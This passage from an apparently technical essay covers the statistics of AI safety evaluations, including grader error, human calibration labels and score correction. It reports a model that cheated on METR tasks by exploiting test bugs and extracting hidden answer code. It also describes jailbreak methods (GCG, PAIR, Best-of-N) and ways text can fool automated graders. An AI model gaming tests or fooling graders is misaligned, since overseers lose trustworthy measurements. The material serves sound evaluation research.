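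Generalized linear mixed models, the kind that Keller and colleagues recommend, can handle several sources of variation at once. They work with log odds, the logarithm of the chance of a flag divided by the chance of a pass, because effects on that scale can add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. For a safety test the model could be

log odds of a flag = typical level + template effect + item effect + grader effect

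Each effect is the amount by which one template, item or grader differs from the typical level. These are random effects, meaning that the statistical model treats them as draws from a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation. A template effect represents whatever the template's variants share, such as how persuasive the story is. An item effect represents how readily a request leads to a flag compared with others from the same template, and separating it from chance requires several responses per request. A grader effect represents strictness, and estimating it requires several graders to label the same responses. An extra term for each pair of item and grader can capture disagreement over particular responses between graders that are equally strict overall.

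Log odds of −1.99 correspond to a flagged rate of 12%. A template effect of +1 raises the rate to 27%, and one of −1 lowers it to 5%. The increase is larger than the decrease, so if the typical template has a rate of 12% and the effects have a standard deviation of 1, the average rate over all templates is nearly 16%. An evaluator who converts the typical level back into a percentage would publish a rate that is too low.

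An ordinary average can't show where the variation comes from. In NIST's example from a reasoning test, models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical validity. On the table task, models answered each question more consistently, but results differed more from question to question, so an evaluator would want more questions for the table task and more repeated runs for the logic task. Estimated item effects can also help identify faulty items, such as a harmless request that almost every model gets flagged for.

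Mixed models can also produce narrower intervals. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models gave nearly the same estimates of generalized accuracy as averaging, with less uncertainty. The added precision depends on further assumptions, particularly that the effects follow the distribution the mixed model specifies. Evaluators can partly check this for item effects when there are many items, but they can't check it for grader effects with only three graders.

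### Why a bigger test can have a worse interval

All the intervals so far that come from averages treat the grader and its instructions as fixed. In simulations, Messing found that when evaluators leave out the variation due to prompt wording, temperature and choice of grader, their 95% intervals contain the true value less and less often as they add items. Adding items narrows the interval but doesn't correct the error that a particular wording or grader introduces into the score.

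Suppose that another reasonable choice of grader and instructions would typically shift the old model's score by 1.5 points (a standard deviation), and that the evaluators want the average over all such choices. The ordinary interval leaves this shift out:

| Requests | Ordinary 95% interval | Standard error with the shift (points) | Real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 6.4 points | 3.6 | 92% |
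| 400 | ± 3.2 points | 2.2 | 85% |
| 1,600 | ± 1.6 points | 1.7 | 65% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.6 points | 1.5 | 32% |

The variance formula in Messing's paper divides the variance between items by the number of items, but divides the variance between wordings only by the number of wordings. If a test uses a single wording, adding more items doesn't reduce the error that comes from wording.

Messing measured these parts for safety labels, using 141 responses to AILuminate prompts, three graders, five wordings of the graders' instructions and three temperatures. Disagreement between graders over particular responses made up 44% of the variance of a single label, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. Disagreements over particular responses average out over items, so they don't explain why coverage falls in a longer test. Differences in the graders' overall strictness and in how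 each grader reacts to a wording remain however many items are added. Messing projected that doubling the items would cut the score's variance by 38.7%. The cut would be 50% if all the variance depended on the number of items, so more than a fifth of it must come from sources that more items don't reduce.

In these data, ordinary intervals had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that included all the measured sources. For ratings of political ideology, coverage was 49% and 93%. The 44% share is less certain, because about 94% of the labels were "safe" and the share rose to 87% when Messing used log odds instead of plain probabilities. Wording may also have a larger effect than the experiment measured, because a language model wrote the alternative instructions and probably made them more alike than different people would.

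An evaluator can get a first estimate of the effect of wording from a pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, which takes 450 calls. With only three wordings, the resulting 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% to 90% of the time unless the evaluator corrects them by simulation. Messing treats temperature and grader, unlike wording, as fixed choices because there is no natural population of graders to sample from. A report should give the effect of changing them next to the score, for instance as a separate flagged rate for each grader.

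The ordinary interval is still valid for a narrower claim. If the evaluators report only how often this grader, with these instructions, would flag the old model's responses, 1.62 points is the right standard error. An interval that also accounts for the grader's mistakes requires human labels.

### Prompts that nobody drew at random

Miller describes the population that a test's questions are drawn from as hypothetical, and a sceptic could say that it doesn't exist. People who write safety prompts pick the dangers that worry them, copy each other's ideas, and sometimes keep only the prompts that worked on an earlier model. So it isn't clear which requests a 95% interval for "requests of this kind" applies to.

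*Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, argues that larger tests and tighter intervals improve only the estimate of performance on the benchmark's own distribution, and don't show that this performance carries over to what the benchmark is supposed to represent. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) similarly criticizes recent work on confidence intervals, including Miller's, for focusing too much on finite-sample uncertainty. For example, if a fifth of real harmful requests are of a type that the test leaves out, and the old model gets flagged on 30% of those, its rate on real requests is 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30% = 15.6%. A test with 4,000 independent prompts of the original types would still give an interval of about 11% to 13%.

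The objection doesn't affect the rate on these 400 requests, since the randomness in the responses is real and the rate doesn't depend on a larger population of prompts. Evaluators can also draw requests at random from a log of actual use or from a large pool, as MLCommons did when it divided AILuminate's prompts into two sets. If they don't, the interval only describes how much the score would vary if the same process produced another 400 prompts. That is still useful, because if the interval reaches 15.2% even on this generous assumption, the evaluators haven't shown that the rate is below 10%.

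Accounting for how the prompts were produced can widen the interval a good deal, because another version of the test might have other authors as well as other prompts. Suppose five people wrote 80 of the requests each, and labels for prompts by the same author have a correlation of just 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.02 = 2.6, and the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.6 points, almost as much as with the 40 templates. Five authors are too few to estimate that correlation well, so the evaluators would learn more from hiring new authors than from asking the same five for more prompts.

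## Checking the grader against human labels

The standard error of 1.62 points measures how much the old model's flagged rate could vary by chance. To learn how far the flagged rate is from the violation rate, evaluators need people to label some of the same responses. These responses, with both human and grader labels, form a calibration set. In the invented example, experts read all 400 of the old model's responses and found 40 violations, of which the grader had flagged 36. Most evaluators can't afford to have people label every response, so they have to decide which ones people should read and what they can conclude from the labels.

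### Writing the rule

The labellers need a written rule that covers awkward cases, such as partial answers, answers with warnings, and instructions that wouldn't work. Suppose 10 of the old model's 40 violations are partial answers full of warnings. Under a rule that excuses those, the violation rate is 7.5% instead of 10%. Improving the grader wouldn't show which figure is right, because that depends on what counts as a violation.

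METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, had an extreme case of this in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task forbade, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores those attempts:

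| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The model's work is the same in all three rows. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can measure. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide. None of the rules is obviously right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if it had tried.

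### Choosing responses and labelling them blind

The responses that humans label should come from the same models, prompts and scaffold as the test, because a grader can do well on one model's responses and badly on another's. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend including several models for this reason. They would also like equal numbers of violations and acceptable responses, but admit this is hard because nobody knows which responses are violations until someone has labelled them.

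A random sample is the simplest choice and, according to *Metric Match* (2026), the usual one for work that corrects a score with human labels. But if 10% of responses are violations, a random sample of 100 will include only about ten violations, too few to measure sensitivity. Evaluators can do better by sampling separately from the responses the grader flagged and those it passed.

Suppose the experts had labelled all 48 flagged responses but only a random 88 of the 352 that the grader passed, and had found 36 violations among the flagged responses and one among the 88. The 88 are a quarter of the passed responses, so we would estimate four violations among all 352 and a sensitivity of 36 / (36 + 4) = 90%. This takes 136 labels instead of 400, but the estimate is imprecise. One violation in 88 is compatible with anything from one to about 22 among all 352, so the sensitivity could be anywhere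 from 62% to 97%. To narrow that range, the experts would have to label many more of the passed responses, most of which are refusals.

A validation sample stratified by the grader's own labels needs weighting before overall agreement is calculated. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests with text, images and sound, used such a sample and therefore reports a population-adjusted figure.

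Two or three people should label each response without seeing the grader's verdict, the name of the model or each other's labels. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, had older labels from annotators who could see an earlier grader's assessment. These labels were expected to inflate agreement for any grader that resembled the earlier one, so the study used them only to develop and select graders, and validated them in a separate blind study. Evaluators who adjust a grader's instructions should likewise set aside some labelled responses for validation, because a grader will look too good on the examples used to tune it.

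### Sensitivity, specificity and J

The labels for the old model fit in a small table:

| | People: violation | People: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Grader passes | 4 | 348 | 352 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

The sensitivity of 90% is calculated from the first column of counts alone and has a Wilson interval of 77% to 96%. The specificity of 96.7% is calculated from the second column alone, and its interval is 94% to 98%. The sensitivity estimate is rough because only 40 of the 400 labels are violations.

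Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is 0.900 + 0.967 − 1 = 0.867, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.77 to 0.96. J is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 93.3% here and ranks graders in the same order as J.

They favour J because of what it does to comparisons. If the true violation rate is *x*, the grader flags

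flagged rate = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

so a difference between two models' true rates shrinks by a factor of J. With a J of 0.867, a true fall of 4 points would appear as 3.5. This assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, which is the reason for labelling responses from both.

### Why agreement and kappa mislead

Many papers report only how often the grader and the experts agree. In the example, they agree on 384 of 400 responses, or 96%. But a grader that passed every response would agree 90% of the time, since the experts judged 90% of the responses acceptable.

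Cohen's kappa tries to allow for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The grader flags 12% of responses and the experts 10%, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 80.4%, and kappa is (0.960 − 0.804) / 0.196 = 0.80. The grader that passes everything gets a kappa of 0, as it should. The trouble is that kappa also changes with the violation rate, as this table shows for a grader whose sensitivity stays at 90% and specificity at 96.7%:

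| True violation rate | Agreement | Kappa | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3% | 0.87 | 96% | 0.87 |
| 10% | 96.0% | 0.80 | 75% | 0.87 |
| 2% | 96.5% | 0.49 | 36% | 0.87 |

As violations become rarer, the same grader's agreement with human labels rises slightly, but its kappa and precision fall sharply. A kappa from one test is therefore weak evidence of how well that grader will perform on a safer model.

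In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of simulated counselling, the grader agreed with two experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of responses, but the kappas were only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that one label was much more common than the other. The low kappas could reflect this imbalance or poor performance on the rarer label, and the full table of counts is needed to tell which. The study also dropped responses that an expert had marked as neutral, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

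Collot and colleagues give an example in which choosing a grader by its agreement with human labels leads to a different choice from using J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Among 1,000 responses with 83 violations, grader A had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while grader B had 57% and 92%. B agreed with the human labels more often (90% versus 85%), but A had the higher J (0.61 versus 0.49). In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy, which ranks graders in the same order as J, identified the grader that was best at ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain agreement.

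However, J does not account for chance error. Grader A flags 19.6% of the responses and B flags 11.6%, so A's flagged rate has a larger standard error. Dividing each J by the standard deviation of a single label gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B. A shrinks the difference between models less but adds more noise, so at this violation rate an evaluation would need almost the same number of responses with either grader to detect a small difference. Evaluators should publish sensitivity and specificity as well as J, so that readers can do this calculation.

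### Recalculating a published validation table

Papers sometimes report error rates with the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) reports that two experts checked an automated grader on 270 responses. The grader was correct on 234, with a precision of 94.4%, a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. The paper takes the last two figures to mean that the grader is "rarely too strict" and misses one violation in ten, but both are percentages of all 270 responses. A false positive rate should be a percentage of the non-violations, and a false negative rate a percentage of the violations.

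But 3.7% of 270 is 10 responses and 9.6% is 26, which together make up exactly the 36 mismatches. So both rates are shares of all 270 responses. The false positive rate should be a share of the acceptable responses, and the false negative rate a share of the violations. The precision makes it possible to recover the counts. If 10 flags were wrong and 94.4% were right, about 169 were right, and that leaves 65 acceptable responses that the grader correctly passed:

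| | People: violation | People: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 169 | 10 |
| Grader passes | 26 | 65 |

The grader missed 26 of 195 violations and wrongly flagged 10 of 75 acceptable responses, an error rate of 13.3% in both cases. Because the published precision is rounded, either count of correct labels could be off by one or two, but both error rates would stay near 13%. Youden's J is about 0.73.

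The grader has the same error rate, 13.3%, on violations and non-violations. It makes fewer false flags than misses only because 72% of these responses were violations. Said and Sani conclude that their published attack success rates are probably too low, which is reasonable for their test. But on a model with a violation rate of 10%, the same error rates would produce a flagged rate of 0.1 × 86.7% + 0.9 × 13.3% = 20.7%, more than double the true rate.

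### Near-chance accuracy under attack

The most alarming evidence about graders comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels on responses to adversarial prompts. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set, and put them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked directly and also used four kinds of attack:

- GCG adds a string of characters to the prompt and adjusts it until the model starts to comply.
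- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but also uses a grader's verdicts as feedback.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly.
- Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies and keeps the response that looks most harmful to a grader.

People rated each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a response as harmful if it scored 3 or more. The ratings were based on willingness to help, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid outside labellers for the other 4,272. When the researchers rechecked 90 of the outside labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of them.

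They then compared the labels with four published graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. To measure accuracy, they used 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and attack, so that guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was about 57%. The HarmBench classifier got 45% on direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on direct requests to the larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for flagging a response didn't help much. On Llama's responses, JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

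These errors can change which attack looks most effective. The researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the grader's precision to remove the expected false flags. In the case the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. An attack that makes thousands of attempts has thousands of chances to trigger a false flag. If a model never broke the rule and the grader had a specificity of 99.9%, 10,000 attempts would still produce about ten false flags.

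Taking the majority verdict of several graders wouldn't solve the problem, because the graders tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labelers. The researchers also checked the fourth grader on responses that the other three had all got wrong. One grader's accuracy fell from 59% overall to 30% on those responses. If the errors were independent, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. Some of the fall could come from mistakes in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every accurate grader look wrong at once.

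The paper also includes a subset of 41 requests on which average accuracy was 70%. The researchers chose those requests because the graders had done well on them, so selection explains some of the improvement.

### What labels on flagged responses can show

People labelled only responses that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers did this because most attacks fail, and labellers would otherwise have spent nearly all their time on plain refusals. But as a result, the labels can't show how accurate the grader is on responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

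In the invented example, suppose the experts had read only the 48 flagged responses. The grader would be right about all 36 violations and wrong about all 12 acceptable responses. On a subset with equal numbers of each, it would be right half the time, no better than a coin flip. Its J over all 400 responses is 0.87. The results differ because the flagged subset leaves out every acceptable response that the grader got right.

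The four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't select the responses, so the selection didn't force their accuracy to 50%. But it would push the accuracy of any grader that makes the same kinds of mistakes as StrongREJECT towards 50%, and the study found that graders do share mistakes. The near-chance result therefore applies to a hard subset of responses, those that one grader had already scored as harmful, and not to all responses to attacks. It still matters for anyone who uses an attack to search for responses that a grader will flag, because the search will tend to find such cases.

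By the paper's counts, only 22% of StrongREJECT's labelled flags in this sample were correct. The paper lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because the paper also states that ratings become less frequent from harmless to harmful. The sample was therefore unbalanced until the researchers balanced it, although the paper describes it as "relatively balanced".

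That 22% is a precision, which can be measured with labels on flagged responses alone. Measuring sensitivity would also require labels on the responses that StrongREJECT passed, and nobody checked those for violations. In the invented example, 36 correct flags out of 48 give a precision of 75% however many violations the grader missed, but the sensitivity would be 90% if it missed 4 and 47% if it missed 40.

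Correcting a success rate with precision alone also ignores missed violations. Multiplying the old model's 12% by 75% gives 9%, which is too low because it leaves out the four violations the grader missed. The correction can also lower the rate too much when an attack needs only one success. If a request has five flagged responses and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

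### Studies that found good agreement

Several other studies found that graders and people mostly agree. They include *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), on undesirable dynamics in AI, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), on models that answer from retrieved documents, and *IndicSafe* (2026) and *IndicSafeEval* (2026), on South Asian languages.

| Study | Responses that people checked | Kappa between grader and people |
|---|---|---|
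| *RAG-Safety-Bench* | 100 answers, with a reference answer for the grader | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Responses to persuasive attacks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | 0.81 to 0.84 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 responses, two people for each | 0.71 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 responses, with four possible labels | 0.64 |
| *MUSE* | 140 responses from attacks over several turns | 0.57 or 0.61, depending on the cut-off |

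The main difference is probably which responses each study sampled. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 800 are plain refusals that any grader gets right. The other 200 are difficult, half of them are violations, and the grader labels them by coin flip. It will be right on 900 of the 1,000, so a study that samples all the responses will correctly report 90% agreement, while one that samples only the difficult ones will correctly report 50%. The full table would reveal the problem, because this grader's sensitivity is 50% and its J is 0.44.

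Easy refusals can't fully explain the kappas in the table, since a grader that guessed on the difficult cases in this example would have a kappa of 0.44, well below most of them. The task also matters, because the grader in *RAG-Safety-Bench* only had to compare each answer with a summary of the expected unsafe answer, while a grader without a reference has to determine what is harmful. The graders also differed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested specialised classifiers from 2024, one built on Llama 2, while *RAG-Safety-Bench* used Claude Opus 4.7. Newer graders may well be better on difficult responses, but these studies can't confirm that because they labelled different responses.

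Adversarial prompts alone don't seem to make graders unreliable. Both *IndicSafeEval* and Said and Sani used them and got reasonable results. Automated search attacks, which use odd strings of characters or thousands of attempts, could cause more grading errors. Testing this would require human labels on responses to such attacks, including both those that current graders flag and those they pass. Until that is done, an evaluator who uses these attacks shouldn't rely on a kappa measured on ordinary conversations.

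### Errors that depend on the subject, the style or the model

A grader's average sensitivity can hide large differences between topics. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. The study had no human reference labels, so its evidence is about how consistent graders were with themselves and each other.

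Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured the effect of changing only the grader. They used Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and mostly decides whether an attack succeeded by matching keywords or patterns. They then used a language model, Grok 4.1, to regrade about 23,000 responses from three models. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

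To decide which grader was right, Erez and colleagues used a third language model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier. Garak's own graders matched it 72% of the time in the 22 categories, and Grok 89%. The averages conceal a lot:

| Attack category | Garak's own grader matches the verifier | Grok 4.1 matches the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
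| Encoded requests | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Repeating training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |

Garak's graders did better in four categories, so replacing all the graders gave slightly lower accuracy than replacing only 17. A majority vote of three language models reached 88.1% accuracy, a little below Grok alone.

The swap shows that the success rate depends on the grader. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence, since the verifier is also a language model and may make some of the same errors as Grok. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses to check the verifier, which matched 93% of the labels, with 10 false flags and 4 misses. The sample had only about eight responses per category, too few to trust the verifier in any particular one. Seven of the ten false flags came from two categories.

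A grader's errors also tend to run in one direction. In *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of planted social media posts that bias an assistant's answers, five authors reviewed 5,160 of a grader's judgments and agreed with 94.2%. All 301 errors came from a set of 4,200 judgments. In 265 of these errors the grader had labelled a neutral response as slanted, and in only 11 had it missed a real slant. Without correction, the grader would have overstated the share of slanted responses in that set by about 6 percentage points. Agreement in that set ranged from 98.5% for advertisements to 89.9% for celebrities, so the error would also change with the mix of subjects.

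A response's style can also affect the verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which starting a response with an apology shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. If the new model apologises before giving harmful instructions and the grader passes those responses, its flagged rate will drop even though it helps fraudsters as often as before. UK AISI adds that graders can prefer longer responses or particular keywords. They also tend to give higher marks to models from their own family, which matters if a developer grades its new model with a related one. People can also deliberately write text that manipulates a grader, and a calibration set of ordinary responses won't show how well the grader resists it.

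### When people disagree

Errors in human labels make a grader look worse than it is. Suppose a single labeller recognises 95% of violations and 98% of acceptable responses, and 10% of responses are violations. The labeller will correctly mark 9.5% of all responses as violations and wrongly mark another 1.8%. Of these, a perfect grader would flag only the 9.5%, so it would appear to miss 1.8 / 11.3 = 16% of violations. With a majority vote of three such labellers, it would appear to miss about 1%, provided that their mistakes are independent. Often they are not, because people tend to misjudge the same ambiguous responses.

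Studies should therefore report how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappa between people was 0.76, close to the 0.71 between the grader and people. In *MUSE*, the kappa between people was lower than the grader's at one cut-off (0.56 against 0.61) and higher at the other (0.69 against 0.57). Only 50 responses had two human labels, so these differences may be due to chance.

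A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that graders gave the same mark out of five as a person for 84.7% of reasoning samples, while two people matched on 80.9%, and takes this as support for using its graders in place of people. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for a similar result of its own. It compared the grader with the average of three people's marks, and averaging removes some of the individual noise that was present on both sides when it compared people with each other. *Chain of Risk* compared its graders with individual people, so this explanation doesn't apply there. Its graders might instead match people more often because they share the majority's view on clear cases and its mistakes on unclear ones.

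The pattern of disagreement can also show where the rule is vague. When *IndicSafe* gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", kappa rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. The paper attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases, but this small rise leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Evaluators can have a senior reviewer settle disputed labels, as *IndicSafe* did, but they should also keep the original labels, because a violation is weaker evidence when the experts disagree about it.

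### A regression for human and automated graders

With labels from several people, graders and models, evaluators can estimate many of these effects together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out UK AISI's framework for this, which uses the same family of regression models as NIST's report. It treats people and automated graders alike as graders, each with its own strictness. For a violation test, a simple version is

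log odds of a flag = typical level + grader effect + model effect + effect of this grader on this model

The last term is an interaction, and it can detect a grader that favours models related to it. In the invented example, suppose people find 40 violations in each model's 400 responses, while the grader flags 48 of the old model's and 32 of the new one's. On the log-odds scale, the grader's violation rate is 0.20 higher than the human rate for the old model and 0.25 lower for the new one. Because the human rate is the same for both models, the fall in the grader's rate from 12% to 8% comes entirely from the interaction. An analyst who left that term out would wrongly attribute part of the fall to the new model.

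Evaluators can extend the regression with a separate effect of response length for each grader, which shows whether an automated grader flags or favours long responses more than people do. They can also group the graders into people and machines, so that the regression estimates the typical difference between the groups as well as each grader's own strictness.

The framework can also help explain a poor agreement score. In one example, Dubois and colleagues simulated marks from several people and automated graders, and the usual measure of agreement came out below zero. Agreement rose substantially when they adjusted for each grader's average strictness, because the graders had mostly disagreed about how generous to be rather than which answers were better. An evaluator can deal with a consistently harsh grader much more easily than with one whose verdicts vary unpredictably.

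All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how biased real graders are. In a violation test, the grader effect can also hide errors that cancel out. A grader that misses 20 of 40 violations and wrongly flags 20 of 360 acceptable responses flags 40 in total, the same number as the people, so its estimated effect would be zero even though its J is only 0.44. Evaluators can fix this by adding the human verdict on each response to the regression, which then estimates the grader's behaviour separately for violations and acceptable responses, like sensitivity and specificity.

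## Correcting the score for the grader's errors

When only some of the responses have human labels, evaluators can correct the grader's score in two ways. They can measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then use them to estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. Or they can treat the grader's verdicts as predictions of the human labels, measure the average difference between the two, and adjust the score by that amount.

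### Working backwards from the flagged rate

The flagged rate mixes correct flags on the share *x* of responses that are violations with false flags on the rest. In terms of Youden's J, it is

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × *x*

A model that never broke the rule would still have a flagged rate of 1 − specificity, and every point of true violations adds J points. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / J

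Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for screening tests that misdiagnose some patients. On the old model's responses, the experts measured the grader's sensitivity as 90% and its specificity as 96.7%. With those values, the estimator corrects the 12% that the grader flagged back to the 10% that the experts had counted.

Suppose nobody has read the 400 responses from either model, but the evaluators have human labels for 300 other responses. The grader flagged 85 of the 100 violations and passed 194 of the 200 acceptable responses, so its sensitivity is 0.85, its specificity is 0.97 and its J is 0.82. The old model's corrected rate is (0.12 − 0.03) / 0.82 = 11.0%, and the new model's is (0.08 − 0.03) / 0.82 = 6.1%. The correction increases the fall from 4 points to 4.9 because the grader's errors had multiplied the difference between the two rates by J.

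Both corrected rates are lower than the raw ones. Misses and false alarms cancel only when the true violation rate is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.15), or 16.7%. Below that, false alarms outnumber misses, so the raw score overstates the violation rate.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language-model graders and supply the accompanying statistics. They treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their formulas have to be translated for a safety test. Their "specificity" *q*₀ is the sensitivity to violations here, their "sensitivity" *q*₁ is the specificity, and their raw score is the unflagged rate. For the old model, their formula corrects 88% to 89.0%, which is equivalent to a corrected violation rate of 11.0%. Entering the flagged rate of 12% without also swapping *q*₀ and *q*₁ would give −3.7%.

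### The error bar after correction

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each one has its own chance error. Lee and colleagues combine them as follows, with *f* for the flagged rate:

variance = [ *f*(1 − *f*) / *n* + (1 − *x*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / *a* + *x*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / *v* ] / J²

Here *n* is the number of graded responses, and *a* and *v* are the numbers of acceptable responses and violations that people labelled. The formula is based on how much *x* changes when each estimate changes slightly, and it assumes that the labelled responses are separate from the graded ones. For the old model, an error of one point in the specificity changes the corrected rate by (1 − *x*) / J, or 1.09 points. An error of one point in the sensitivity changes it by only *x* / J, or 0.13 points, because few responses are violations.

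The old model's standard error was 1.6 points before correction. Dividing by J raises it to 2.0, even if the evaluators know the grader's error rates exactly. Uncertainty about the specificity raises it further, to nearly 2.4, and uncertainty about the sensitivity adds very little. The new model's corrected standard error is 2.2 points.

To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which helps when the counts are small. The old model's 95% interval is then 6.1% to 15.9%, compared with 8.8% to 15.2% for the raw flagged rate. They also simulated a much worse grader, with error rates of 10% and 30%, on 1,000 graded and 200 labelled responses. The corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few true values where the grader's errors cancelled out.

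They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini graded the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for each of six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

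Correction can make an estimate less accurate. If the old model's true rate is 11%, its raw flagged rate is one point too high on average and has a standard error of 1.6 points, for a combined (root-mean-square) error of 1.9 points. The corrected rate doesn't have this bias, but its error is 2.4 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that Greiner warned epidemiologists about this trade-off in 2003. The raw rate's main weakness is its interval, which contains the true rate about 90% of the time with 400 requests but only 12% of the time with 10,000.

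### Which responses people should label

Because specificity matters so much more than sensitivity in this example, the evaluators should spend most of their labels on acceptable responses. For a grader with small error rates, Lee and colleagues show that the interval is shortest when

labelled violations / labelled acceptable responses ≈ (flagged rate / unflagged rate) × √( (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − specificity) )

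For the old model this ratio is 0.136 × 2.24, or about 0.3, so 300 labels should cover 70 violations and 230 acceptable responses. The evaluators don't know the grader's error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of perhaps ten responses of each kind and use it to divide the remaining labels. Ten responses are too few to measure a 3% error rate, but a rough division is good enough because the standard error changes little near the best division.

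Here the recommended split reduces the standard error only slightly, from 2.5 points with an equal split to 2.4. The example's split of 100 and 200 also gives 2.4. The reduction would be larger if the grader had labelled an unlimited number of responses, so that the calibration set was the only source of uncertainty. The standard error would then be 1.6 points with an equal split and 1.3 with the recommended one.

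At a true violation rate of 11%, people would have to read about 640 random responses to find 70 violations. Evaluators can instead take violations from elsewhere, such as an earlier test in which they were more common, because the formula uses only the grader's error rates and not the violation rate of the calibration set. But the grader must make errors at the same rates on those responses as on the ones in the current test.

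### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023 as a general method for combining a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. It doesn't require the grader's sensitivity or specificity, but people must label a random sample of responses from the model under test.

Suppose the grader has labelled 400 of the old model's responses and flagged 48 of them (12%). The evaluators draw 200 more responses at random and have both people and the grader label them. People find 25 violations (12.5%). The grader flags 28 responses (14%), 21 of them correctly and 7 wrongly, so its flagged rate on these 200 responses is 1.5 points too high. PPI subtracts that excess from the flagged rate on the first 400, which gives 12% − 1.5% = 10.5%.

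The same calculation looks different if it starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate + (flagged rate on unlabelled responses − flagged rate on labelled responses)

The PPI estimate is 12.5% + (12% − 14%) = 10.5%. The grader flagged a larger share of the labelled responses than of the others, which suggests that the random sample happened to include too many violations. PPI lowers the human rate to correct for this.

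It lowers the rate by the full two points, though, as if every flag were a violation. PPI++, a later version, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

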